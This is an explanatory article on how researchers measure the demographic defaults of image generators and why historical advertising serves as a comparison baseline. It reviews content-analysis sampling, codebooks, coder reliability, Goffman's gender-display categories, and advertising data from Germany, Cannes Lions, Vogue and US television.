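# Measuring demographic defaults in image generators against historical advertising baselines

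## What is a demographic default, and why compare it with advertising?

A text-to-image model, or image generator, produces a picture from a written request called a prompt. The prompt "a person driving a new car" doesn't specify the driver's gender, race or age. A short story could leave these out too, but a realistic picture has to show a face with some skin colour, and most viewers will see the driver as a man or a woman and form a rough idea of their age.

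Such requests are underspecified prompts, which ask for a person without stating gender, race, age or another demographic characteristic. *A Friendly Face* (2023), an early study of the problem, compared prompts such as "a portrait of a threatening person" and "a portrait of a friendly person" on three generators of the time. Many, though not all, of the personality traits in the prompts produced images that reflected demographic stereotypes social psychologists had already recorded.

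A generator's demographic default is the distribution of perceived traits it produces when the prompt leaves them open. Measuring it takes many runs because chance affects each image. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) measured some defaults using four phrases ("a person", "a human being", "an individual" and "someone"), each with a request for a photorealistic result. The study ran each phrase 400 times on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and 400 times on OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Software classified the 3,200 faces, labeling 94% of Google's as women, 71% of OpenAI's as men, and about 96% of each generator's as white.

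Those totals hide large differences between prompts. OpenAI's generator produced men 99% of the time when prompted with "a human being", but women 73% of the time when prompted with "someone". A default therefore depends on both the generator and the wording of the prompt, and any single figure for a model is an average over the prompts the researcher chose.

Both companies have since released newer generators, but defaults remain. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, asked four models, including GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, for a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony, and all four produced a white couple. Users can specify what the picture should show, which usually works, but less often when the request goes against a strong default. In scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's test pictures showed a stereotype the prompt hadn't asked for, explicit requests for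 the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for its opposite 54%. Dai and colleagues deliberately chose scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards a stereotype, so these rates describe strong defaults rather than everyday prompts.

Representation is how often a group appears, and portrayal is how it is shown, including its role, setting, pose and expression. A set of car pictures could show equal numbers of men and women but place every man on a mountain pass and every woman outside a school. In Balestri's pictures, women often wore blush and warm-toned make-up, while men more often appeared in flatter, cooler light.

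A baseline is the reference distribution with which a researcher compares a generator's output. Without one, a researcher who finds 71% men in the output can't tell whether men are overrepresented. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that Hunyuan, a Chinese model, gives about 90% Asian faces when the prompt specifies no demographics. That share looks unremarkable compared with the population of China but would look very strange compared with that of Brazil.

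### Where defaults come from

An image generator learns from a large collection of captioned pictures, much of it scraped from the web. A good part of its default comes from who is in those pictures and which words accompany them. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) measured this for a public collection of 400 million image-caption pairs in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. Their software found almost 200 million people who appeared large enough to classify, and labelled 42% of them men and 35% women.

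How training pictures are captioned matters as much as how many people of each group they show. For each of a few thousand words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", Girrbach and colleagues calculated the share of pictures captioned with that word that showed women. They then did the same for pictures that two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion produced for those words. A straight line fitted to the two sets of figures accounted for a little under two thirds of the variation in the generated pictures. The generators had learned from a larger sister collection, so the match is, if anything, surprisingly good. But it doesn't rule out exaggeration, because a model that turned every mild skew in its data into a severe one could still fit a steep straight line well.

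Developers also discard some pictures before training, which can shift the default by accident. In 2022 OpenAI trained two otherwise identical image models, one on its full data and one on data filtered to remove sexual and violent pictures. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced mostly men, and the filtered model produced almost only men. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. The company suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that its filters might also be biased. It then gave extra weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filters had removed too often, which brought both changes down to about 1%.

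Tuning after the main training can shift demographic defaults again, sometimes on purpose. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that for prompts such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", 79% of the people in GPT-4o's images were male, against 86% for the older DALL·E 3. The company planned to improve the balance by adding more diverse examples at this later stage. Other shifts are side effects. Developers often make faster versions of a generator that need fewer computing steps per picture, and *DefaultShift* (2026) tested several of these on 32 occupations. Compared with their reference models, one fast version increased the gender skew, another reduced it slightly, and two left it about the same.

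Many systems also rewrite or reinterpret the user's prompt before they make a picture, and this last source of defaults is the hardest to see from outside. When OpenAI tested DALL·E 3 with early users, the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the company responded by tuning ChatGPT, which rewrote users' prompts for the generator, to add more varied descriptions of people to vague prompts. Early versions sometimes went too far, adding people to scenes that had none or giving human characteristics to things that weren't human.

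Rewriting can also push the other way. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, studied generators that pass the prompt through a language model with fixed instructions from the developer. For prompts that named only an occupation, they turned the intermediate result back into text and found gendered words the user had not typed. Many of those words disappeared when they removed the developer's instructions. The traits in the recovered text matched those in the finished picture 64% of the time, so the rewriting stage accounts for part of the default, but clearly not all of it.

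This history also explains an apparent contradiction in OpenAI's own documents, where DALL·E 3 skews female in 2023 and 86% male in 2025. The 2023 finding describes what early users asked for, before the company adjusted the rewriting, while the 2025 figure comes from a fixed set of prompts about individuals. This difference in prompts probably explains most of the gap, though nobody outside the company can check. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, tested only models they could run on their own machines because commercial services conceal this kind of hidden prompting and can change it without notice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes the training data only in a few general sentences and reports no test of gender or race defaults. Outside researchers therefore mostly have to treat a commercial generator's default as a property of the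 whole service and measure it in the finished pictures.

### Perceived traits

Every percentage so far depends on a person or a piece of software assigning a face to a category. If the face is an actor's in a photograph, that judgement could be wrong, and someone could check it by asking the actor. A generated picture shows no real person, and Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues write in *Stable Bias* that such figures have "no inherent gender or ethnicity". Viewers still read some of their features as signs of gender or ethnicity, and studies can count those readings, which are called "perceived traits". "Woman" in a table of results means that coders (people who assign the categories) or a classifier (software that does so) categorized the figure as a woman.

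Researchers classify the people in generated pictures in different ways. Vandewiele and colleagues sorted 15,000 pictures of hospital staff into men and women by eye, which they found easy because the generators gave nearly everyone pronounced sexual characteristics. Luccioni and colleagues distrusted fixed labels, so they generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named a gender or an ethnicity and used software to group them into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then checked which clusters the pictures of each profession fell into.

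Race is harder to identify in pictures than gender. The classifier that Girrbach and colleagues used found no clear cue to race or ethnicity for more than half of the people it examined. Software can measure skin colour from the pixels instead, but lighting and make-up affect the result. Balestri measured darker skin on average in Google's mostly female pictures than in OpenAI's mostly male ones, although a classifier labelled nearly everyone in both sets white. Balestri suspected that blush accounted for part of the difference.

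### Why advertising

Many studies take population or labour statistics as the baseline. Luccioni and colleagues did so for 146 occupations. In the American figures, women held 47% of these jobs on average. Among software-written captions that mentioned a gender, only 38% mentioned women for one version of Stable Diffusion, and 20% for DALL·E 2. The comparison is sensible, but it measures pictures against people, and a census doesn't record how often a picture of a car shows a woman at the wheel or whether she is smiling.

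Advertisements are staged, so the people in them were deliberately chosen, unlike the drivers who happen to appear in a news photograph of a motorway. The brief for a car advertisement may well have read "a person driving a new car", leaving the art director to fill in the driver's demographic traits, as an image generator does when given a similar prompt. A large set of past advertisements records how people in the trade filled in those traits. Advertisements are also easier to compare with generated images than a census is, because people describe themselves in a census, while coders of advertisements usually know nothing about the people pictured beyond what the image shows. Their counts, like those for generated images, are therefore of perceived traits.

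For more than fifty years, researchers have applied content analysis to advertisements, with trained coders counting features by fixed written rules. The rules cover portrayal as well as representation, and because they are published, researchers can also apply them to generated pictures.

Advertisers now use image generators to make advertisements, so generated images and traditional advertisements increasingly serve the same purpose. In *The Face of Persuasion*, Aghazadeh and Kovashka (2025) took real advertisements from an existing research collection, used generators to produce new ones from short statements of each advertisement's message, and ran the same classifier over both. In the car category, men made up half of the people in the real advertisements and between 70% and 100% in the generated ones, depending on the method, so the generators were not simply copying the advertising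 industry's habits.

The main reason for caution is that advertising was never a neutral sample of society. Advertisers cast people they expect to appeal to their target customers, who have been only part of the population. In Aghazadeh and Kovashka's collection, 64% of the people in the real advertisements looked male and 73% looked white, and software judged that nearly four fifths of the advertisements addressed the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia. A generator that matched such a record would reproduce the industry's past choices, including any that critics objected to over those fifty years.

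The advertising baseline is also not wholly independent of the generators compared with it. Balestri notes that advertising is part of the online imagery that generators learn from, and that studies of advertising have found light skin dominant there too. A generator may therefore resemble the advertising record partly because it trained on some of those advertisements.

A baseline is only a description, and making it a target is a further decision. OpenAI, in its 2025 addendum, declines to name one "correct" balance. Three possible targets come up often. Under a real-world standard, the people in generated pictures should match the present population of a country or of a given occupation. Under an advertising standard, they should match the people whom advertisements have shown in comparable scenes. Under an ideal standard, they should match a distribution that someone defends as the right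 one, such as the equal shares that Park and colleagues measure against or the 50% men that Aghazadeh and Kovashka call ideal.

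## How do researchers count who appears in advertisements?

To compare generated pictures with historical advertisements, researchers have to count both in the same way, so they need to know how earlier studies counted the advertisements. Much of the method goes back to guidelines in Harold Kassarjian's *Content Analysis in Consumer Research* (1977), which describes content analysis as objective, systematic and quantitative. "Objective" means that the categories are defined precisely enough for two people working separately to reach the same result. "Systematic" means that researchers apply the same rules to include or exclude every advertisement, so they can't keep only those that suit their hypothesis.

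Kolbe and Burnett (1991), in *Content-Analysis Research*, checked 128 published studies against Kassarjian's guidelines and found a general need for improvement, so it helps to read how researchers reached a percentage before using it as a baseline.

In *Ethnic Minorities in Advertising*, Roßner and Eisend (2023) studied how often ethnic minorities appear in German advertisements, how advertisers portray them, and whether television, magazines and YouTube differ. They describe their procedure in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

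### Choosing the advertisements

The population of a content analysis is the full set of advertisements that researchers want to describe. Nobody keeps a list of every advertisement in a country, so researchers choose some media and a period, and use the advertisements that ran there to represent the rest. Roßner and Eisend chose Germany partly because it is a large advertising market with a long history of immigration. They accepted that findings from one country might not hold elsewhere.

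For television, the researchers recorded two popular private channels, RTL and ProSieben, every other day for 30 days in June 2021. The 15 sessions lasted two to three hours each and rotated between morning, afternoon and evening, since advertisers buy different hours to reach different people. For print, they took the two most widely read magazines in each of several genres, such as news, sports, beauty, cars and gardening. They used one issue a month, up to twelve per magazine, and kept every advertisement that filled at least a third of a page.

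YouTube was harder because it chooses advertisements for each viewer. Roßner and Eisend tried to imitate an average user. They played trending videos in music, gaming, news and films, rotating the order so that YouTube would not classify them as, say, a gamer. They also browsed in private mode and cleared the viewing history and cookies. YouTube still selects advertisements by location, so they recorded in several German cities and villages. They call the result "semi-representative", which seems fair.

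Other studies sample at fixed intervals. *Does the Audience Matter?* (James, 2017), an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, compared *Ebony*, a magazine with a mostly Black readership, with *Vogue*. James took four issues a year from 2004 to 2007, excluded advertisements without women, and coded every fourth one that remained. Sampling at a fixed interval keeps the researcher's preferences from influencing the selection. Because she had excluded advertisements without women, her sample can serve as a baseline for how each magazine portrayed women, but not for women's share of the people pictured.

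### Duplicates and exclusions

Roßner and Eisend's raw collection held 6,397 advertisements, and more than half were repeats.

| Medium | Collected | After removing duplicates | After exclusions | Characters coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 1,412 | 486 | 378 | 1,224 |
| Magazines | 2,529 | 2,110 | 447 | 672 |
| YouTube | 2,456 | 478 | 305 | 965 |
| Total | 6,397 | 3,074 | 1,130 | 2,861 |

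Removing duplicates changes what the count measures. Suppose a detergent brand airs one commercial forty times while forty small firms each air one commercial once. If researchers count every airing, the family in the detergent commercial makes up half of what viewers saw. If they remove the repeats, it is one casting decision among 41. Roßner and Eisend removed the repeats, so their figures describe what advertisers made. This is probably the better choice for a comparison with image generators, because a generator's default is more like a casting decision than like what a viewer sees in an evening. A critic worried about what audiences absorb might prefer to count airings.

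The next cut removed advertisements with animated or cartoon characters, trailers for films and television programmes, advertisements for music videos, and the media's advertisements for themselves. It took out about a fifth of the remaining television commercials and nearly four fifths of the magazine advertisements. Cartoons and trailers can hardly account for so many magazine pages, so most of the missing advertisements presumably showed only a product and had no human characters to code. A share of "people in advertisements" therefore refers only to advertisements that contain people, which may be a minority in print.

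### Choosing what to count

Researchers usually code either the whole advertisement or each character in it, and this choice, called the unit of analysis, can change the result a great deal. If nine of ten advertisements show one man each and the tenth shows nine women, women make up half of the characters but appear in only one advertisement.

Roßner and Eisend coded up to ten characters per advertisement, which keeps a single crowd scene from dominating the sample. But the average television commercial still contributed more than three characters, and the average magazine advertisement one and a half. Print therefore supplied 40% of the advertisements in the final sample but only 23% of the characters, so a figure for all media together is weighted towards television and YouTube. For the product codes they counted advertisements instead, because a product's price doesn't depend on how many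 people appear with it.

Counting characters can also make differences between groups look more certain than they are. The usual statistical tests treat each character as a separate piece of evidence, but one team usually casts everyone in a commercial, and if it wants a white family, it casts four white people at once. The German sample may have this problem, since its 2,861 characters came from 1,130 advertisements. The same problem arises when researchers count several people per generated picture.

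### Writing the codebook

The codebook turns the research question into a form that a coder can fill in. Roßner and Eisend's had eight variables.

| Variable | Codes |
|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | no; yes; cannot tell |
| Ethnicity | white; Black; Asian; Mediterranean European, Arabic or Middle Eastern; South or Latin American; other |
| Gender | female; male; transgender; child or infant; cannot tell |
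| Setting | business; home; outdoors; social setting outside the home; several settings; other |
| Occupation | white-collar or professional; middle-class working; blue-collar; family or children; celebrity; other; unknown |
| Interaction | one ethnic group only; two groups; three; four or more; cannot tell |
| Product value | inexpensive; expensive; unknown or a service |
| Product type | technical; nontechnical |

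The researchers adapted most of these codes from earlier studies. The occupation codes, for instance, come from Bowen and Schmid's 1997 study of magazine advertisements, and the interaction codes from Bang and Reece's 2003 study of children's commercials. Reusing codes makes results easier to compare across decades, but it also repeats the compromises made in the earlier studies.

Age is a common variable in this literature, but the German codebook doesn't have it. Children are a value of gender there, so an eight-year-old girl counts as a child and not as female. The study can show the share of children among the characters, but not whether the women in German advertisements are younger than the men, which is one of the first things a researcher might want to check in a generator's output. That would require a separate age variable, typically with a few broad bands such as child, young adult,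 middle-aged and older.

In a well-designed variable, every character fits exactly one code. The occupation variable doesn't always meet this standard because it lists "celebrity" and "family or children" alongside kinds of work, so an actor playing a dentist at breakfast with her sons could fit several codes. More often, the advertisement gives no clue to a character's job, since many people in advertisements are simply holding the product. About six in ten characters were coded as "other" or "unknown".

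Researchers need to code product type carefully so that they compare like with like. A broad class such as "technical" would put a car and a phone together. A researcher who wants a baseline for "a person driving a new car" needs a codebook that records the specific product category, or has to go back to the advertisements and code it.

### Coding and settling disagreements

Roßner and Eisend had two graduate students code the advertisements, a woman and a man, one from an ethnic minority and one from the majority. Mixing the coders makes sense because the categories concern how people look to others, and two coders with the same background might agree for reasons that other viewers wouldn't share. One of the researchers trained them. Coders usually train by practising on sample advertisements and comparing their answers, and the researcher rewrites any rule they interpret differently.

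Both students then coded every advertisement independently. In some studies, the second coder checks only a portion to save work. Coding independently lets researchers measure intercoder reliability, which Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, define as the extent to which independent judges make the same coding decisions. The German study reported it as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa was far higher for gender than for occupation or interaction.

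A third coder settled the cases on which the two students disagreed. Researchers have to calculate reliability before this step, because afterwards only one answer per character remains and there is no disagreement to measure. The final table also doesn't show which answers were contested, so a character whom one student saw as white and the other as Mediterranean counts the same as one on whom they agreed.

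### Goffman's categories of gender display

The variables so far cover who appears, where, and with what product. Two people can share all those codes and still look very different if one stands upright, firmly gripping a tool, while the other leans against the first with a tilted head. The vocabulary for such differences comes largely from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied around 400 pictures in the late 1970s. He argued that gestures that seem like natural expressions of masculinity or femininity are learned conventions. Advertisers rely on them heavily because a still picture must convey its story at a glance, without sound or movement.

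Goffman, in *Gender Advertisements*, sorted his pictures under six headings:

- *Relative size*: height stands for social weight, so the man is usually taller. When a woman is the taller one, the man is nearly always her social inferior, often a servant or tradesman in costume.
- *Feminine touch*: women trace, cradle or caress an object, or barely touch it, where a practical hand would grip it. Touching one's own face or body belongs here too.
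- *Function ranking*: when a man and a woman work on something together, the man directs. Goffman included scenes of instruction, and noted that men in the kitchen or nursery often look ridiculous or do nothing.
- *The family*: pictures pair mothers with daughters and fathers with sons, and the father often stands slightly apart, as if on guard.
- *Ritualization of subordination*: this covers lying on beds and floors, bending one knee, tilting the head or body, smiling more broadly than the other person, and clowning like a child. Goffman also put here the arm that a man lays around a woman's shoulder.
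- *Licensed withdrawal*: women drift mentally out of the scene. They cover their mouths, put a finger to their lips, lower their eyes or gaze into the distance, apparently relying on someone else to keep watch.

Goffman never claimed to have measured how common the patterns he described were. By his own account he collected the pictures "un-randomly", and he warned that they didn't represent advertisements in general. Once he had settled on a pattern, he said, he included almost all the exceptions he came across, and he printed them at the end of each series with a special border. He also suggested that readers test for a convention by imagining the sexes switched. If the new picture looks odd, the original probably follows one.

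The test is useful for noticing a pattern, but measuring its frequency requires a sample drawn before anyone knows what is in it. Kang (1997), in *The portrayal of women's images in magazine advertisements*, used such a sample of advertisements from *Vogue*, *Mademoiselle* and *McCall's* published between 1979 and 1991. According to James, Kang used Goffman's categories as codes and added two. Body display records how much of the body the picture exposes, and independence or self-assertiveness records how self-reliant and confident the woman appears. James also describes a study from about the same time by Jean Umiker-Sebeok, who used nearly 40 magazines and added location, freedom of movement and risk-taking.

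To code a category, researchers break it into signs that a coder can see. Coders may disagree about whether a woman in an advertisement is subordinate, but they usually agree about whether she is lying on a bed or floor. They answer yes or no for each sign, and the researcher adds up the answers. This method loses context, which Goffman relied on constantly. A mechanic lying on a garage floor under a car would score the same as a model lying on a rug unless the codebook has a rule to distinguish them.

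Goffman also noticed that women often take up "feminine" poses next to another woman. He suggested that such pictures have two slots, one supporting and one supported, which advertisers then fill. Coders who look for bent knees only among women will miss any among men, so they need to code every figure in the sample and compare the rates for women and men.

Goffman's categories also require different numbers of people. Relative size and function ranking need at least two people in the frame, normally a man and a woman, and the family category needs more. A low rate of function ranking across a magazine may simply reflect how many of its advertisements show one person, so the sensible denominator is the set of pictures in which the display could have occurred. Pictures generated from "a person driving a new car" will often show one person, so researchers can code them only for touch, posture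 and gaze.

### What software can take over

Hand coding is slow, which limits the period and range of advertisements a study can cover. *Advertising Gender*, a 2019 conference paper by Wevers and Smits, sets out a method for examining thousands of advertisements from Dutch newspapers published between 1920 and 1990, using digitised pages from the National Library of the Netherlands. Face-detection software first selects the advertisements that contain people. A neural network trained to classify gender then estimates whether each face belongs to a man or a woman. The software also records the size and position of each face, and similar layouts are clustered to look for arrangements that recur and change over the decades.

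Wevers and Smits meant these measurements to stand in for parts of Goffman's scheme. Face size represents relative size, and position helps show who has the leading role. In their example, a Coca-Cola advertisement from August 1959, a man with a bottle sits at the centre of a group with two women and another man. The software can find the four faces and identify the middle one as a man's.

The substitution works only up to a point. A face takes up more of the picture when its owner is closer to the camera, so a short woman in the foreground can appear larger than a tall man behind her. The central figure may be in charge or may be the target of everyone else's laughter. Licensed withdrawal is a worse problem because its typical signs are a turned head and a hand across the face, and face detectors are more likely to miss hidden faces, so the people missed would disproportionately be those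 with the trait under study. Wevers and Smits themselves also point out that the gender classifier has only two categories and was trained on modern pictures, so it may not work well on a newspaper from 1925.

In film and video, researchers can also measure time. The Geena Davis Institute, an American organisation that studies representation in film, television and advertising, worked with Google and engineers at the University of Southern California on GD-IQ, software that measures how long male and female characters appear on screen and how long they speak. These measures distinguish a woman who crosses the background for two seconds from a man who talks for twenty-five, whereas a character count weights them equally. The institute pairs the software with human coders, who judge things like a character's occupation or whether she is filmed as a sexual object.

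That division of labour fits most of the variables in this literature. Software is good at coding features that can be located or measured in the image, such as the number, position and size of faces, the apparent lightness of skin, and the angle of a tilted head. It can usually classify the perceived gender of an adult facing the camera. It is less reliable on age and ethnicity, as Girrbach and colleagues' trouble with ethnicity showed. Setting falls in between, since a kitchen is easy to recognise but a laptop on a kitchen table could make the scene either home or business.

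Function ranking, family relations and occupation still call for judgement, because a coder has to look at the whole picture and understand what the people in it are doing together. Newer AI models that accept images and answer in words can attempt these codes too, if a researcher gives them the codebook and asks, for example, who is instructing whom. Their answers are also judgements, so they need the same checks as a graduate student's: written rules, practice cases, and a comparison with someone who coded the same pictures independently.

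## What does the advertising record show, and how good a baseline is it?

Eight years before he published his guidelines, Kassarjian did a content analysis of American magazine advertisements from 1946, 1956 and 1965. Black people appeared in well under 1% of the advertisements, although about a tenth of Americans were Black. Their roles changed more than their numbers. In 1946 advertisers cast them mostly as servants and labourers, and by 1965 more often as entertainers, athletes and professionals.

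Courtney and Lockeretz followed in 1971 with a study of women in general-interest American magazines. Advertisers left Black people out almost entirely, but they often included women. However, only 9% of the women in the advertisements had a working role, compared with 45% of the men. A useful baseline therefore has to measure how people are portrayed as well as how often they appear.

### Combining the studies

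Each of these early studies covered a few magazines in one country. A meta-analysis combines many such studies to find patterns across them. Roßner and Eisend know of only one meta-analysis of advertising counts before theirs, which Eisend published in 2010 and which combined 64 studies of gender roles in television and radio commercials. Eisend found that stereotyping was widespread and mainly concerned the jobs and status that advertisers gave to men and women. It had declined over the years, but almost only in countries with a high score for "masculinity", an index of how far a national culture prizes competition and keeps men's and women's roles apart. An old baseline may therefore be badly out of date for one country and still roughly right for another. Eisend also argued that advertising follows changes in society more than it causes them.

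Roßner and Eisend combined 34 papers published between 1977 and 2022, which gave 116 estimates of an ethnic minority's share of the people in a country's advertisements. They left out samples from media aimed at a particular minority. The representation ratio is the minority's share in the advertisements divided by its share of the population in the year of the sample. A ratio of 1 means that a group appears as often as its share of the population would suggest, and a ratio of 0.5 means that it appears half as often.

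In the Western countries (the United States, Canada, Britain and the Netherlands), the minority share of people in advertisements rose by about 3.5 percentage points a decade, but the ratio of that share to the minority share of the population showed no trend. Roßner and Eisend conclude that Western advertising became more diverse only because the populations did.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the estimate behind it is too rough to detect even a change that most people would call progress. The estimated Western trend in the ratio is 0.07 a year, with a standard error (a measure of how far chance could throw the estimate off) of 0.29. If a minority went from half its population share to full parity over thirty years, its ratio would rise by less than 0.02 a year.

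The estimate is rough because it includes Hong Kong, Japan and South Korea, where some ratios are very large. If white people were 0.1% of a country's population and 20% of the people in its advertisements, their ratio would be 200. The average ratio across all the estimates is 9.4, which isn't representative of any Western country. There is good evidence that minorities' share of the people in Western advertisements rose, but it is still unclear whether it rose relative to their share of the population.

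White people were the overrepresented minority in the three Asian markets. Their overrepresentation shrank over time, but its size is uncertain because only four estimates in the collection count white people separately as a minority.

### Ordinary advertisements

The advertisements Roßner and Eisend collected in Germany in 2020 and 2021 show how much the medium matters. German statisticians don't record ethnicity, so the researchers compared their results with the share of the population that had a migration background, which was 27.2%. That figure includes white immigrants, so it's only a rough stand-in for ethnicity.

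| Medium | Minority share of characters | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Television | 35.5% | 1.31 |
| YouTube | 34.7% | 1.28 |
| Magazines | 18.6% | 0.68 |
| All three | 31.3% | 1.15 |

Minorities were overrepresented on screen and underrepresented in print in the same country at about the same time. Roßner and Eisend suggest that online media and most television stations have younger audiences who care more about diversity.

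Majority characters were also about twice as likely as minority characters to appear as professionals or other white-collar workers (6.7% against 3.0%), while minority characters were twice as likely to appear in sports settings (5.4% against 2.7%). Both groups advertised a similar mix of cheap and expensive products.

The largest gap was in how often characters appeared without anyone from another ethnic group, which was true of 62% of majority characters and 23% of minority characters. Roßner and Eisend treat this as a stereotype, but group size probably explains part of it. Even if directors cast people at random, members of the smaller group would appear with other groups more often.

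Clément Bellet and Martina Pocchiari studied gender on a much larger scale, using more than two million television advertisements that aired in the United States between 2010 and 2020. Under Universitat Ramon Llull's plan for the project, the researchers extract information about gender from the advertisements' text. They then surveyed Americans about which gender they associated with items and settings, from clothing to kitchen appliances, and used the answers to score how gendered each advertisement would seem to viewers.

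*Gender Representation, Stereotypes, and Consumer Beliefs* (Bellet, 2026) describes men and women as "broadly balanced" in presence but portrayed in strongly gender-typed ways, especially men. According to Erasmus School of Economics' *Men are most stereotypically depicted in TV advertisements compared to women*, men appeared stereotypically twice as often as women. Advertisers occasionally linked women with cars or technology but rarely showed men outside conventional masculine settings. These patterns barely changed over the decade, apart from a slight decline in stereotyping after 2017.

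Television advertisements showed about as many women as men overall, but the balance differed by product. Men dominated advertisements for transport, sport, business and alcohol, while advertisers associated women with household products and personal care. The overall average would therefore be the wrong baseline for testing the prompt "a person driving a new car".

Bellet and Pocchiari also compared the advertisements with data on who buys what. The casting matched people's beliefs about customers better than it matched actual purchases. For example, most people in the survey thought women were the main buyers of cleaning wipes, tea and children's products, but in the purchase data men bought them more often. Marketers had the least accurate beliefs, especially those in junior and mid-level jobs. A generator that learned from advertisements may therefore have picked up the advertising industry's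 mistaken beliefs about customers.

### Award winners

The longest regular series covers films that were shortlisted or won at Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's best-known awards festival. The Geena Davis Institute published the latest report in the series in 2026, covering 2006 to 2025. Women made up 33.9% of characters in 2006 and 47.6% in 2021. The share has fallen since, to 43.7% in 2023, according to Cannes Lions' *New report from The Geena Davis Institute looks at representation* (2024), and 41.5% in 2025.

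The share of characters of colour nearly doubled, from 25.9% to 51.5%, but not steadily. It rose from 40.6% in 2020 to 54.6% in 2021, fell to 46.3% in 2022, and then rose back above half.

Small samples probably explain some of these swings. *Bias & Inclusion In Advertising* reports that the Geena Davis Institute coded 251 advertisements for 2019, all in English or with English subtitles, and had 2,270 for the previous thirteen years, or about 175 a year. As with the German sample, the number of commercials matters more here than the number of characters, and with 250 commercials chance could move a share of 40% by up to about six points either way. The rise since 2006 is too large and too steady to be chance, but a researcher who used 2021 as the baseline would have a figure for characters of colour eight points higher than one who used 2022.

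The series also covers age, which the German study left out. In 2025, people aged 60 and over were 9.7% of characters, compared with about 13.5% of the world's population, a ratio of about 0.7. They were 10.9% of male characters and 7.9% of female characters. A generator that makes its women younger than its men would match this pattern in advertising.

Broad categories can hide differences within them. Jones, in *Is there Representation in Cannes Lions Film and Film Craft Work?*, reports from the institute's presentation that the men of colour in these films had a wide range of skin tones, while the women of colour mostly had light or mid-range skin. A count of "women of colour" would miss this difference, as would a generator test that used the same category.

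### Fashion archives and advertising budgets

*Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) combines survey experiments with a software analysis of more than 300,000 images. Most were film posters and pages of American *Vogue* from 1970 to 2023, so only part of the archive is advertising. The software labelled about 84% of the people inside the magazine white. On pages the team could link to a fashion house or other advertiser, the white share was usually similar: 84% for Chanel, 88% for Gucci, 97% for Elizabeth Arden and 73% for Gap.

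White models also took up more space, averaging 0.26 megapixels of a scanned page compared with 0.18 for Asian models. Measuring area is a sensible addition to a headcount, which gives equal weight to a person who fills the page and one who stands in the corner.

A long archive needs to be divided into periods, as American *Vogue* covers show. White models were on more than 70% of the covers in every year but one between 1970 and 2016. From 2019 to 2023, Black models were on more than a quarter of them. An average over the whole period would mostly reflect the years up to 2016.

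AlDahoul and colleagues also examined 14,184 advertisements that other researchers had gathered with Google searches for terms such as "fast food" and "cosmetics". An AI model described how each advertisement portrayed the people in it, and the team searched the descriptions for keywords. Of the advertisements that portrayed someone as sensual, 95.5% did so with a woman. Of those that portrayed someone as dominant, 88.8% did so with a man. Three human coders checked a sample of the model's labels and found 88% of them correct.

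Some of the other results from these advertisements are less secure. AlDahoul and colleagues write that women were more likely than men to appear at full length, as on film posters, but in their published counts men are slightly ahead, at 57% to 55%. They also report that 26% of Middle Eastern models and 16% of Black models looked angry, fearful or disgusted, against 12% of white models. They acknowledge that software for reading expressions can have racial biases, so the gap could come from the advertisements, the software, or both.

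Digiday's *Heineken uses hard numbers to foster better representation in social media ads* describes a study by CreativeX, a company that analyses advertisements for large brands. The study covered 108,000 images and videos from 2,191 brands, with $804 million of spending behind them, from 2022 to 2024. In 2024, 33% of characters had the lightest skin tones and 10% had the deepest, down from 17% in 2022.

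These are a vendor's figures for its own clients, mostly big companies. They also show how quickly one advertiser's record can change. Heineken's advertising had about four men for every woman when the brewer first checked, and newer figures put the split at 55% men and 45% women.

### One question, many answers

All the researchers above counted people in advertisements, but their results differ. Even women's share of the characters, about the easiest thing to code, ranges from under 40% to about half.

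| Advertisements | Women's share of characters |
|---|---|
| Cannes shortlists and winners, 2019 | 38% |
| Most-watched YouTube advertisements, 2015–2019 | about 40% |
| German television, magazines and YouTube, 2020–2021 | 45% (men 46%, the rest mostly children) |
| Chinese advertisements | 45% |
| Most-watched Indian advertisements, 2019 | 50% |
| Swedish award nominees, 2019 | 50% |
| US television, 2010–2020 | about half (presence in advertisements) |

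The Chinese figures come from the Geena Davis Institute's study for UNICEF and UN Women, and the Indian figures from its *Gender Bias and Inclusion in Advertising in India*. For YouTube, Google's marketing publication, Think with Google, reports the share of women only separately for white characters (43%) and characters of colour (35%), so the 40% figure is a weighted average of the two.

**Award winners and ordinary advertisements.** American television advertisements in the 2010s showed women at least as often as men, while at Cannes women were about four in ten characters. Product mix may explain some of the difference, since ordinary television has many commercials for detergent and shampoo, which tend to feature women and probably win fewer prizes. But *Black and White*, a report by Komm, the Swedish association of communication agencies, used the Geena Davis Institute's method on 309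 advertisements nominated for three Swedish awards and found almost equal numbers of women and men. Across all six years, though, women had 43% of the screen time and 40% of the speaking time.

Award-winning ads are a poor guide to typical casting, but they show what the industry admires. That can be useful if a company claims its generator matches the best professional work.

Print advertisements are a natural baseline for pose, framing and gaze, because generated pictures are also still images, while a person in a commercial moves through many poses in thirty seconds. They are a less obvious baseline for who appears. Minorities' share of the characters in German magazine advertisements was about half their share in television advertisements, and the readers of a gardening monthly are an odd standard for a general-purpose generator. Still-image advertisements on social media may be a better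 baseline for both pose and who appears, but the public German study covers only video there, and CreativeX's data are proprietary.

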